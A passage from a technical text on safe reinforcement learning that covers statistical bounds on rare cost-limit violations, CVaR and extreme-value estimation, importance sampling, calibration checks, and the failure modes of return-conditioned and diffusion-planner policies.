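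Weighting cannot recover the risk of an action that β never took. If β always picks B, every recorded episode has a cost of 10 and a weight of 0.1. The tail sum and the self-normalised estimate are then both 0, while 1 − F̂(25) is 0.9. The records show only that π's risk lies between 0, if A never exceeds the limit, and 0.9, if A always does. The average weight of 0.1, far below 1, is a useful sign of this problem. A deterministic behaviour policy causes it in every context where π might act differently.

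If several behaviour policies collected the data, it can be enough for each relevant action to have been taken by at least one of them. Chandak and colleagues point out that this requires complete knowledge of all the behaviour policies, because the weights then depend on each policy's probability of taking the recorded action. If the data lack a relevant action, the designer has to collect episodes that include it, take its risk from a simulator, or restrict π to actions that β did take. A fitted critic needs care because it will output a cost distribution for action A even if A never appears in its training data.

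## Rare violations, sample size and calibration

If the designer can run the target policy, the simplest test is to count the episodes that exceed the cost limit. (If the designer has only another policy's records, the confidence bands from the previous section replace the bounds below.) But a fairly safe policy may produce no violations during a test of reasonable length.

### Bounds from clean episodes

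Let p be the exceedance probability. If episodes are independent, the chance of n episodes without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%, because a policy with any higher risk would have violated the limit at least once in more than 95% of such tests:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 100 episodes without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation probability is 2.95%. A bound of p requires ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) such episodes, rounded up.

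| Upper bound on the exceedance probability | Clean episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Tests on physical robots are usually much shorter. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives bounds of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50.

For k violations, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of p at which the chance of k or fewer violations is 5%. One violation in 100 episodes raises the bound from 2.95% to about 4.7%, and it raises the number of episodes needed for a bound of 1% from 299 to 473. As with the earlier confidence bands, the designer has to choose the number of episodes in advance. Planning for 299 episodes but continuing to 473 after one violation would let a policy with a risk of exactly 1% pass about 7.6% of the time. Good policies also often fail the test. One with a true risk of 0.5% has only a 22% chance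 of completing 299 episodes without a violation.

Correlated episodes can make the bound far too low. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may share a setup or an operator, or run continuously. If a floor is wet on one day in 20, and a robot exceeds its limit in every episode on a wet day and in none on a dry day, its risk is 5%. A team that runs 30 episodes on each of ten days has a 60% chance of seeing no violations in 300 episodes, which would give a bound of 1% if the episodes were treated as independent. But the team has only ten independent observations, one for each day, so the correct bound is 26%.

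The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) reset their simulator to a fresh random state before each episode and ran 10,000 episodes per condition, with a cost limit of 100. One simulated car, trained with a penalty on cost, exceeded the limit in 3.7% of episodes, with an upper bound of 4.2%. Random noise scaled to 5% of each sensor's range raised the rate to 18.5%, while the same level of noise in the car's actions barely changed it (4.0%). GS and colleagues trained one policy per algorithm in each environment, so their bounds describe only those policies. Running the same algorithm again would produce a different policy, which would need its own test.

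Testing many policies and keeping the best also makes it more likely that a risky policy passes by chance. A policy with a 3% risk has a 4.8% chance of 100 clean episodes, but among 50 such policies there is a 91% chance that at least one has 100 clean episodes. The usual remedy is to divide the allowed error among the tests. GS and colleagues divide a 10% allowance among all the noise settings in a group. For nine settings, this raises the bound after 10,000 clean episodes from 0.023% to 0.045%, which is a minor drawback compared with the effort of running the episodes.

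### Why CVaR needs more episodes than the average

An estimate of CVaR 0.1 from 100 episodes is the average of the ten most costly. The other 90 only help to locate the quantile q where the tail begins. For a smooth cost distribution and a large sample, the standard error of CVaR δ is about

√{ [v + (1 − δ)(CVaR δ − q)²] / (nδ) },

where v is the variance of the costs in the tail. If costs follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, then 100 episodes give the average a standard error of 1.0. CVaR 0.1 is 33.0 and has a standard error of 4.4. Reducing that to 1.0 would take 1,900 episodes. For CVaR 0.01, the whole estimate would rest on the single worst episode in 100.

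The CVaR estimate also tends to be too low. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula defines CVaR as a minimum over trial thresholds, and minimising over a sample fits the threshold to that sample's noise. Action A costs 100 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, so its true CVaR 0.1 is 100. A sample of 100 episodes with seven high costs gives an estimate of 70, but one with 13 gives 100, so high estimates never offset the low ones. The average estimate is about 88. The estimate of the average cost does not have this bias.

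### Extrapolating from moderately high costs

Extreme-value theory uses episodes with fairly high costs to estimate the probability of higher ones. The designer chooses a threshold u and looks at the excess, G − u, in the episodes that cost more than u. For a wide class of distributions, the excess comes ever closer to a generalised Pareto distribution as u rises:

P(G − u > y | G > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

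The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess and the shape ξ sets how quickly the tail falls away. At ξ = 0 the tail is exponential. A positive ξ makes it heavier, and a negative ξ implies a maximum possible cost of u + σ/|ξ|. If k of n episodes cost more than u, the estimated probability of exceeding a higher cost g is

P(G > g) ≈ (k/n) × [1 + ξ(g − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ).

Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, fit the curve by matching the mean M and variance S² of the excesses:

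ξ = (S² − M²)/(2S²), σ = M(S² + M²)/(2S²).

In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 episodes, the cost limit is 25 and the highest recorded cost is 23. Fifty episodes have costs above 10, and their excesses over 10 have a mean of 3 and a variance of 11.25. The formulas give ξ = 0.1 and σ = 2.7, so the estimated probability of exceeding 25 is 0.05 × (1 + 1.5/2.7)^(−10) ≈ 0.0006, or one episode in about 1,700. Counting violations alone gives an upper bound of 0.3%, or one in 333.

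With only 50 excesses, the estimated shape parameter has a standard error of about 0.15, so values from −0.2 to 0.4 are plausible. In the table, the shape parameter varies while the mean excess stays at 3.

| Shape ξ | Episodes per cost above 25 | Episodes per cost above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 156,000 | never happens |
| 0 | 3,000 | 12 million |
| 0.1 | 1,700 | 177,000 |
| 0.4 | 780 | 6,200 |

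The plausible estimates differ by a factor of 200 at a cost of 25, and the data are insufficient to determine whether a cost of 50 is possible.

The estimate also depends on the threshold. Lowering it to 5 might bring in another 150 episodes, with costs spread evenly between 5 and 10. That would quadruple the number of excesses, but most would come from ordinary episodes. The fitted shape would become −0.25 and the maximum possible cost 24.5, so the model would assign zero probability to exceeding the limit of 25. Raising the threshold to 15 would leave about nine episodes and more than double the standard error of the shape.

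The same fit gives tail averages. With s = k/(nδ), Pérez Mendoza and Godin use

CVaR δ ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ],

which requires the quantile to lie above u and ξ to be below 1, since otherwise the tail average is infinite. (Matching the variance requires ξ to be below ½.) In the example, CVaR 0.001 is 27.4 for a shape of 0.1 and 41.4 for a shape of 0.4. The direct estimate would be 23, the cost of the worst episode.

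Pérez Mendoza and Godin choose the threshold with a series of goodness-of-fit tests and use the ordinary sample CVaR if no threshold passes. They note that passing does not prove that the excesses follow a generalised Pareto distribution. They trained neural networks to hedge a stock option, with CVaR 0.001 as the objective. On ordinary market paths, the extreme-value version and the sample version did about equally well. On 3,000 paths from the 0.1% with the highest option payoffs, the mean hedging error was 10.0 for the extreme-value version and 17.5 for the sample version. They warn that this does not mean overall risk fell by the same amount.

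Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that the generalised Pareto distribution fitted the safety costs of simulated robots better than a Gaussian did. They also report that a single extreme value can change the fit a lot, and that the fit can be poor when extreme and normal costs are close together, because the theory needs a high threshold. They use the average cost as their threshold, which is low for the theory. To get more extreme samples, they reuse data from earlier policies and multiply each cost by the ratio of action probabilities. This preserves the average but distorts the tail. For example, a cost of 100 with a ratio of 1.8 becomes a cost of 180, which may be impossible. It should remain 100 and be counted 1.8 times.

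Like the Weibull curve, this method fails for action A, which has no near misses. Every excess over a threshold of 10 is 90, so S² is zero and the formulas divide by zero.

### Sampling failures more often

In a simulator, the designer can sample difficult starting conditions more often than they normally occur and correct for this with importance weights. The policy stays the same, so the weights compare only the probabilities of the starting conditions. If starting condition x normally has probability P(x) and the test draws it with probability Q(x), each violation in a run that starts from x has weight P(x)/Q(x).

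Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, worked out the best choice of Q when the outcome is still partly random after the start. If f(x) is the probability of failure from x, the variance of the estimate depends on Q only through the sum of P(x)²f(x)/Q(x), which is smallest when

Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f(x).

For example, suppose 1% of rooms are cluttered, with a 10% risk of violation, and the other 99% are open, with a risk of one in 100,000. The total risk is about 0.1%, nearly all of it from the cluttered rooms. The formula splits the test episodes almost equally between the two kinds of room. Each violation then has a weight of about 0.02 in a cluttered room and 2 in an open one. For the same error, the estimate needs about 1/26 as many episodes as ordinary sampling.

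The designer doesn't know f, the probability of failure from a given start, and a good agent fails too rarely for a predictor to learn f from its failures alone. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a predictor on failures from earlier in the agent's training, when the agent was worse. They tested a simulated racing car and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. After fewer than 300,000 training episodes, the typical humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall. By concentrating on starts with a high predicted risk, they needed only 33 episodes on average to find a fall for the median agent.

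Estimating the failure probability is harder than finding one failure, because the test must cover every way of failing in the right proportions. Estimating the humanoid's failure probability to within a factor of three, 95% of the time, took 15,000 episodes with the predictor and 510,000 without it. For the car, it took 750 and 11,000. Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. Under random testing, 36 of them never failed during the evaluation, so random testing could not rank those 36, although their true failure rates differed and did not fall steadily with training.

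The predictor need not give accurate probabilities. Doubling f everywhere leaves Q unchanged, so only the relative risks matter. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) apply this to learned policies for a four-legged robot and robot arms. They train a risk score on the outcomes of earlier runs and use it to choose terrain or external forces. They describe the score as a ranking, not a calibrated probability. For evaluation, they weight outcomes by the recorded sampling probabilities, so a badly scaled score makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. When a new disturbance occurs at each step, though, the weight is a product over steps and can become as extreme as the long-episode weights in the previous section.

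It is worse if the proposal neglects one way of failing. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) tested four systems, mostly with rule-based controllers, that failed between two and seven times in 100,000 runs. One was a pendulum that could fall left or right. An older method learned to produce falls in only one direction and underestimated the risk by 54%. The paper's own method, which chooses each disturbance according to the current state, found falls in both directions. With 50,000 runs per estimate, its average error was between 6% and 18% across the four systems, compared with 28% to 81% for ordinary sampling. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports the same kind of bias in a problem with three failure regions, where one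 method missed the third.

A common precaution is to draw a fixed share λ of the tests from the original distribution. Q(x) is then at least λP(x), so no weight can exceed 1/λ. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this when estimating very low error rates of language models. With λ = 0.1, the largest possible weight is 10. The precaution limits the damage from a poor proposal, but if the proposal undersamples a failure that is rare enough, that failure will still be missing from most tests. The estimate is then too low, and the spread of the weights does not reveal the error.

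Clopper–Pearson bounds do not apply to weighted outcomes, which can take values other than 0 and 1. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an importance-sampling estimator with a finite-sample guarantee for this case.

### Splitting a rare event into stages

Multilevel splitting reaches rare events by way of less rare ones. Cost suits it well, because the total so far never falls during an episode. Any episode that exceeds 25 must first exceed 10, 15 and 20, so

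P(G > 25) = P(G > 10) × P(G > 15 | G > 10) × P(G > 20 | G > 15) × P(G > 25 | G > 20).

The designer runs 1,000 episodes and saves the simulator's state whenever an episode's cost first passes 10. The next 1,000 runs start from these saved states, with fresh randomness, and the share that passes 15 estimates the second factor. The remaining stages work the same way. If each of the four factors is 0.1, their product is one in 10,000. The estimate from the 4,000 runs has a standard error of about 19% of that probability, or somewhat more because runs from the same saved state share their earlier steps. An ordinary test of 4,000 episodes would have a 67% chance of producing no violations.

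According to *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026), the usual guarantees hold for a controlled system only if the saved state contains everything that affects the future, including the policy's own memory if it has one. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026), compares several policies by restarting them from the same near-critical states with the same cost levels. This shows which policy recovers better from those states, but it does not give a new policy's total risk, since that policy may reach such states more or less often than the one that produced them.

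Splitting requires intermediate levels, which action A does not have. Uesato and colleagues rejected splitting for their agents because their only signal was whether the agent had failed.

### Checking a fitted density

The designer should compare the model's predictions with episodes that were not used to fit it and that come from the policy whose returns it predicts. If the episodes came from a better policy, a critic that correctly predicts a poor policy's returns would look inaccurate. *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) freezes one policy, trains every critic on it and compares the critics' distributions with returns collected from the same policy.

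The basic check is to group held-out episodes by predicted exceedance probability and compare each group's predicted risk with its observed violation rate. In a group of 1,000 episodes with a predicted risk of 2%, the expected number of violations is 20, with a standard deviation of 4.4. A count of 25 is consistent with the prediction, but 35 is strong evidence that the model understates the risk. With 100 episodes, the expected number is only two, and the check would often miss even a true risk of 5%. For predictions made partway through an episode, the designer should use one step from each episode, because neighbouring steps share the same outcome.

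*Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups predicted average returns in this way. It splits the data by whole trajectories, with 60% for training, 20% for fitting a correction and 20% for the final check. In a test on a simulated hopping robot, the correction reduced calibration error by about a fifth. Averages are easier to correct than tails because every episode provides information about the average.

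Quantiles can be tested similarly. About 5% of held-out costs should be above the model's 0.95-quantile, or roughly 50 in 1,000 episodes, give or take 14. To test all the quantiles at once, the designer calculates F(G | x) for each episode, the predicted probability of a cost no higher than the one that occurred. If the model is right, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Whole-number costs need an adjustment because they make F jump. For action A, F jumps from 0 to 0.9 at a cost of 0, so the designer draws a random value between 0 and 0.9 for each episode with zero cost.

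Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, show that a forecast can pass these overall tests and fail in the tail. They propose two checks above a high threshold t:

- **Occurrence:** the number of episodes above t should match the sum of their predicted probabilities.
- **Severity:** among the episodes above t, the values of [F(G | x) − F(t | x)] / [1 − F(t | x)] should spread evenly between 0 and 1.

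A model that gives action A a 10% chance of costing 26 passes the occurrence check at 25 but fails the severity check, and its CVaR 0.1 is 26 instead of 100. A model that halves the probability of every cost above 25 fails the occurrence check but passes the severity check. A chance constraint needs only the occurrence check at the limit b, but a CVaR limit needs both. Allen and colleagues also note that no proper scoring rule, the standard kind of accuracy score for forecasts, can separate the true distribution from one with the wrong tail behaviour. A low test loss therefore cannot replace these checks.

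Repeating the occurrence check at several costs around the limit, such as 15, 20, 25 and 30, helps. More episodes exceed 15 than 25, so a bad fit is easier to detect at 15. If a model fails at 15, there is little reason to trust it at 25, but a model that passes at 15 may still be wrong at higher costs.

### Errors that cancel between contexts

Good overall calibration, like the average coverage of a conformal range, can hide errors in one context. If one episode in ten starts in a cluttered room with a 20% risk of violating the limit and the others have no risk, a model that predicts 2% for every episode has the right overall rate but underestimates the risk in cluttered rooms by a factor of ten. The error shows up only when episodes are grouped by room. Grouping them by predicted risk puts them all in one group, where 2% violate the limit, as predicted.

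Allen and colleagues describe an "unfocused" forecaster whose forecasts are too high half the time and too low the other half. The errors cancel exactly, so the overall test of F(G | x) does not detect them. A cost model could do the same by overstating the risk at the start of an episode and understating it when the budget is nearly gone, which is when the agent most needs an accurate estimate.

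The designer therefore has to name the contexts that matter, such as types of room, weather, or ranges of the remaining budget, and repeat the checks in each. Any context the designer doesn't name remains unchecked. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1% in one context takes 299 episodes without a violation, so 20 contexts take 5,980. For 95% confidence that all 20 bounds hold together, each context needs 597 such episodes, for a total of 11,940.

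### Failures that never appeared in the data

In the earlier example, the highest cost in 1,000 episodes was 23, and the estimated chance of exceeding 25 was one in 1,700, or about 0.06%. Suppose a fault also freezes the robot's camera in one episode in 1,000 and leads to a cost of 300. There is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 episodes contains the fault. The recorded costs would then be the same as if the fault did not exist, so no curve fitted to them could account for it. The extrapolated risk would still be 0.06%, but the true risk would be about 0.16%. More calibration tests on episodes from the same source will usually miss the fault too, unless they include several thousand episodes.

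The simple bound of 0.3% still holds here, because it counts violations whatever their cause. Extrapolation gives a lower figure by assuming that the worst episodes are more extreme versions of the bad ones already seen. Importance sampling and splitting avoid that assumption, but they can only find failures the simulator can produce. For example, if the simulated camera never freezes, no choice of starting conditions will show what happens when a real camera freezes.

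## Policies conditioned on a target cost

A return density can be used to define a new policy as well as to measure the risk of an existing one. If some recorded episodes combined a high reward with a low cost, an agent can imitate the actions that β took in them. The user controls the agent by choosing a target return z = (R, G), such as a reward of 500 and a cost of 10, and can change the target without retraining.

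### Reweighting the behaviour policy

The policy to imitate is β's choice of action in the episodes that went on to have return z. Call it β_z(a | x). After context x, β takes action a with probability β(a | x), and the return then has density f(z | x, a). The product of the two is the joint density of the action and the return. By Bayes' rule, dividing it by the overall density of z gives the probability of the action given the return:

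β_z(a | x) = β(a | x) × f(z | x, a) / f(z | x).

The ratio is above 1 for actions that lead to z more often than β's actions do on average, and below 1 for the others. An action that β never takes keeps a probability of zero.

If returns are discrete, probabilities replace the densities. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) use this version in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* and point out its link to distributional critics. A critic fitted to β learns f(z | x, a), so a designer who already has one can calculate β_z directly.

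### Learning the policy without the densities

Most methods fit neither density. The decision transformer (2021) is a neural network with the same architecture as a language model. The designer labels every step of a recorded episode with that episode's return, then trains the network to predict the recorded action from the context and the label. For n episodes of H steps, the loss is

−(1/nH) Σ ln p(a | x, R) + Φ,

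where the sum runs over all recorded steps and Φ is a penalty that keeps the network well behaved. Apart from the penalty, the average loss is lowest when p(a | x, R) equals the share of action a among steps with that context and that return, which is exactly the reweighted policy. The network never needs f(R | x), because it only compares actions within episodes that have the same label.

Dividing the network's output by β(a | x) gives the ratio f(z | x, a) / f(z | x) but neither density on its own, so the network cannot supply an exceedance probability. A user who requests a cost of 10 gets an action but no indication of whether that cost is likely or almost impossible.

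The constrained decision transformer (2023) adds a cost label to the reward label. The user sets a target for each at the start of the episode. After each step, the reward target falls by the reward received, and the cost target falls by the cost received. For example, targets of 500 for reward and 10 for cost become 499 and 9 after a step with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1.

If the user sets the cost target to the limit b, the running target is the remaining budget. In Wachi and colleagues' experiments, episodes lasted 200 to 1,000 steps, but the network received only the ten most recent steps, so the running targets were its only record of earlier costs. The running target becomes negative once the cost so far exceeds the initial target. The network then has to extrapolate, because no recorded episode has a negative remaining cost.

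Users often request the highest reward in the dataset and a cost equal to the limit. Wachi and colleagues tested this choice on nine simulated robot tasks with a limit of 20. The average cost was within the limit on seven of them, but it was 2.23 times the limit for a four-legged robot moving in a circle, and only 1% of the limit for a two-legged walker. Part of the problem may be that the episode with the highest reward need not have cost exactly 20, so the user may be requesting a combination that no recorded episode produced.

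### Selecting luck

The two-action example shows a deeper problem. Action A costs 0 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1, action B always costs 10, and β picks them equally often. Suppose the user, wanting a safe policy, requests a cost of 0. The probability of A is then

0.5 × 0.9 / 0.45 = 1.

Only A produced a cost of 0, so a policy conditioned on a cost of 0 always picks A. It exceeds the limit of 25 in 10% of episodes, twice as often as β. A policy conditioned on a cost of 10 always picks B and never exceeds the limit.

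| Request | Probability of picking A | Probability of exceeding 25 |
|---|---|---|
| None (β itself) | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| Cost of exactly 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Cost of exactly 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of exactly 100 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Cost of at most 25 | 0.47 | 0.047 |

The average cost is 10 in every row. The table has no row for a target cost of exactly 25 because no recorded episode had that cost. For that target, the formula divides zero by zero, and a network's output depends on how it interpolates.

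In 100 recorded episodes, A leads to a cost of 0 in 45 and a cost of 100 in five. Conditioning on a cost of 0 discards the five bad episodes, as if the agent could choose the outcome along with the action. More data would not help, because the calculation already uses the exact probabilities. The density f(z | x, a) contains the missing information, since its area above 25 is 0.1 for A and 0 for B, but the return-conditioned policy uses the density only at the requested return.

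Choosing a better target does not always solve the problem. The following example is adapted from one that Brandfonbrener and colleagues give for rewards. Suppose a careful action exceeds the limit in 1% of episodes and a careless one in 99%, and all other episodes have zero cost. If β takes the careful action only 1% of the time, each action accounts for half of its zero-cost episodes (0.01 × 0.99 in both cases). A policy conditioned on zero cost therefore picks each action half the time and exceeds the limit in 50% of episodes. The only other recorded outcome is the high cost, and conditioning on that makes the policy choose the careless action nearly every time.

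### A bound based on return coverage

Luck matters less when actions almost determine what happens. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a bound for returns that β produces with positive probability. Each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and the theorem has three conditions:

- **Return coverage:** from every starting state, β produces the target return with probability at least α.
- **Near-determinism:** the reward and next state are fixed functions of the current state and action, except with probability at most ε at each step.
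- **Consistency:** the running target falls by each reward received.

With unlimited data and a network that matches the reweighted policy exactly, the average return then satisfies

target − average return ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H².

The proof bounds how far the outcome can land above or below the target, so the same argument applies to costs. If ε is zero, the policy achieves its target in every episode, even if the starting state is random. A cost target at or below b then keeps the probability of exceeding b at zero.

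A one-step example shows that the dependence on ε/α cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. The only action earns a reward of 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. If the user requests a return of 1, the coverage α is also ε. The average return is ε, so the policy falls short of the target by 1 − ε, while the bound is 1 + 2ε. Making the environment more deterministic does not reduce this shortfall, because the requested return becomes rarer at the same rate.

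Dividing the costs in the two-action example by 100 puts them on the theorem's scale, with H = 1 and ε = 0.1. A target of 0 has a coverage of 0.45, which gives a bound of 42 in the original units, while the actual miss is 10. A target of 10 has a bound of 40 and an actual miss of zero. The bounds are nearly equal, so they would not help a user choose the safe target.

Coverage also determines how much data the method needs. Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the extra error from training on N recorded episodes. Their bound grows with 1/α and shrinks only as N^(−1/4), so halving it requires 16 times as many episodes.

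The coverage of a good return can be exponentially small in the horizon H, even in a deterministic environment. In one example, a better route earns 1 per step and a worse one earns 0.5, but at each step the behavior policy β keeps going with probability 0.1 on the better route and 0.5 on the worse one. Any positive return that both routes can produce is more likely to have come from the worse route. Only returns above H/2 identify the better route, and they occur with probability at most 10^(−H/2). For 20 steps, the data would need around 10 billion episodes to include such a return.

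Low costs can be just as rare. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, and at each step β picks an action with a cost of 1 with probability 0.1 and a harmless action otherwise. The probability of an episode with no cost is then about 10⁻⁴⁶, even though about 90% of the recorded actions are harmless. A critic trained by bootstrapping can learn from individual steps, but a return-conditioned policy has no zero-cost episodes to imitate.

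For the same reason, these policies can fail at stitching, which means combining good parts of different episodes. Suppose some recorded robots start in a corridor, reach a doorway and always take a high-cost route from there, while others start at the doorway and take a safe route. The data include a way from the corridor to the doorway and a safe route from the doorway. But no episode that began in the corridor had a low cost, so β_z is undefined in the corridor for a low-cost target.

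Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a simulated point that had to move around a wall to reach a goal. The decision transformer failed because its input included the whole history, and every recorded episode with that history had continued past the turn to the goal. A simpler network that received only the current state did almost as well as methods based on bootstrapping, but it also failed when the data included additional episodes that led away from the goal.

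### The bias bound for continuous returns

A continuous return has zero probability of equalling any exact target, so the coverage condition above can never hold for it. Wachi and colleagues replace that condition with three requirements on the density:

- The density at the start, η = f(z | s₁), must be above zero, where s₁ is the starting state.
- C, the highest value of f(z | x) in any context, must be finite.
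- c(δ), the largest change in the density between z and any return within 2δ of it, must be small in every context.

δ is the size of the ordinary noise in each step's reward and cost. ε limits larger deviations, where a reward or cost is more than δ from its predicted value or the next state is unexpected. The theorem also assumes that, given the past states and actions, β's actions do not depend on past rewards and costs. A driver who reacts to random differences in cost would break this assumption. The assumption is unnecessary if δ is zero.

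Let J be the pair of average returns that the trained policy produces. For n recorded episodes, the full bound is

‖J − z − (H²/√n) F(z)‖ ≤ [2C̄(H²ε + δ) + H²c(δ)] / η + H²√(ν/2),

plus a remainder that shrinks faster than 1/√n. The left side is the larger of the errors in reward and cost, and C̄ is the larger of C and 1. F(z) is a random error from the finite dataset that averages to zero. The last term covers the network's limitations, with ν measuring how far the best available network is from the reweighted policy. Under suitable conditions F varies smoothly with z, so results for one target are informative about nearby targets, and Wachi and colleagues use this to search for good targets during deployment.

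The first term on the right is the bias of β_z itself. Its proof follows the miss from the start of the episode to the end:

1. In each context, compare the average return still to come under β_z with the running target. Multiply the size of the difference by f(z | x) and call the product φ(x). At the start, φ is η times the quantity to be bounded.
2. The miss in one context is at most the average miss in the next context under β_z. The probabilities in that average contain f(z | x) in the denominator, so multiplying by f(z | x) cancels it. What remains is an average over β's own actions of f(z | x, a) times the next miss.
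3. If the action nearly determines the next context x′, then f(z | x, a) is close to f(z | x′), and the product is close to φ(x′). The approximation adds at most 2εHC + Hc(δ) per step.
4. The last step adds at most 2εHC̄ + 2δC. Adding up all H steps and dividing by η gives the first term.

Step 3 introduces the effect of luck. In the two-action example, the density at a cost of 0 changes completely once the outcome of A is known, so no such approximation is possible.

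The network term comes from a simpler argument. If the network's action probabilities differ from those of β_z by up to √(ν/2) on average, each of the H steps can change the return by up to H times that amount. But the proof applies ν to the one requested return, while ν averages the mismatch over all the returns in the dataset. It can therefore be small even if the network fits a rare target badly. The corresponding bound of Brandfonbrener and colleagues accounts for this by dividing by the coverage α.

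### What the bound requires in practice

Consider only the cost return of a 1,000-step episode, and suppose it is spread evenly between 0 and 1,000, so that η is 0.001. Let C̄ take its lowest possible value of 1, and set δ and the other error terms to zero. If a surprise occurs in one step in a million, the bound is

2 × 1,000² × 0.000001 / 0.001 = 2,000.

Since the cost return must lie between 0 and 1,000, a bound of 2,000 provides no information. To guarantee a bias below 1, ε must be below 5 in 10 billion. For an even spread, the bound is 2H³ε, so it falls quickly as episodes get shorter. With ten steps, an ε below 1 in 2,000 is enough to keep the bias below 1.

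Requesting a reward as well as a cost makes the condition harder to meet. If reward and cost are spread evenly over a square with sides of 1,000, η falls to one in a million, and a bias below 1 requires ε below 5 in 10 trillion. These are worst-case figures, and real policies may do far better. Simulated physics is often deterministic once an episode has begun. When it is, the gaps Wachi and colleagues measured are more likely to come from poor coverage or imperfect training than from luck.

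The two theorems also don't directly cover the common case of a task with a continuous reward and a whole-number cost. An exact pair of reward and cost targets then has zero probability, so it doesn't meet the requirement of positive probability in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' result. The pair also has no finite joint density, so it fails the other theorem's bounded-density condition, which excludes targets with positive probability as well.

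Both theorems concern average returns. For whole-number costs, however, the same kind of proof also limits the risk in individual episodes. In place of the average miss, take the probability that β_z misses the target from context x, and multiply it by the probability that β reaches the target. Each step adds at most 2ε to this product, and the product is zero at the end, when the episode has either reached the target or missed it. Hence

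P(G ≠ target) ≤ 2εH/α.

If half of β's episodes incur no cost and ε is one in a million, a policy conditioned on zero cost over 1,000 steps incurs any cost in at most 0.4% of episodes. In nearly deterministic environments, it is therefore safe to condition a policy on an outcome that is common under β. In the two-action example, the bound for a target of 0 is 44%, and the actual rate is 10%.

### Requesting the best recorded return at every step

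*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the stitching problem by dropping the consistency condition. At every step, the method sets the target to the highest future return that any recorded episode achieved from the current state, instead of subtracting past rewards from an initial target. In the doorway example, a version for costs could get the robot to the doorway and then set the target to the low cost of the episodes that started there.

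With continuous states, the method estimates this best return by quantile regression at a high level, such as 0.99. The right level depends on the data's coverage. In a simulated maze where 10% of the recorded episodes showed the way to the goal, a level of 0.95 worked and 0.85 failed. When only 1% of the episodes showed the way, 0.99 worked and 0.90 failed. On nine standard robot datasets, the method scored a total of 602, compared with 524 for the same simple network with the best fixed target setting. With a decision transformer, the gain was much smaller, from 673 to 688.

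Liu and colleagues prove that their ideal policy does at least as well as any policy with a consistent target. They don't assume a deterministic environment, but the theorem requires one. Suppose one action always earns 0.9 and another earns 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The best recorded return is 1, so their method always picks the second action and earns 0.1 on average, whereas a policy with a fixed target of 0.9 would earn 0.9.

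The method is designed for average reward and has no cost limit. If it were applied directly to costs, it would condition the policy on the lowest recorded future cost at every step, and in the two-action example it would always pick A. A high quantile of reward corresponds to a low quantile of cost, whereas a safety requirement concerns the episodes with the highest costs.

### Planning within a budget

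A diffusion planner generates a whole sequence of future states and actions at once. The designer trains a network to remove random noise added to recorded trajectories. To plan, the planner starts from pure noise and removes it in stages until a plausible trajectory remains. The agent carries out the first action or the first few, then plans again. Without guidance, the plans follow β's distribution of trajectories, p_β(τ).

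Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints*, introduced a planner called TREBI that aims to keep every episode within the budget, not just the average. It looks for a distribution of trajectories with the highest average reward, subject to two conditions. Every trajectory must cost at most b, and the distribution must stay within a divergence D of p_β. They prove that a solution exists if β stays within the budget with probability at least e^(−D):

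q(τ) ∝ p_β(τ) exp(λR(τ)) if G(τ) ≤ b, and 0 otherwise,

where λ sets the preference for reward. Lin and colleagues describe this as satisfying the constraint "with probability one in theory".

That probability applies to the planned trajectories. In the two-action example, the plans that cost at most 25 are those in which A costs 0 and those in which B costs 10. When λ is zero, the planner chooses A 47% of the time, always with a planned cost of 0. But the environment determines A's actual cost, so 4.7% of real episodes cost 100. If A also earns one more unit of reward than B and λ is 2, the planner chooses A 87% of the time. Every plan is still within the limit, but 8.7% of real episodes exceed it, compared with 5% under β.

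The limit on divergence does little to prevent this. Removing the 5% of episodes that cost 100 from β's distribution produces a divergence of only −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that replacing the policy with a distribution of trajectories is exact only if transitions are deterministic. If they are, and the model is accurate, TREBI controls the cost of individual episodes. If transitions are random, the strict constraint applies only to the plans.

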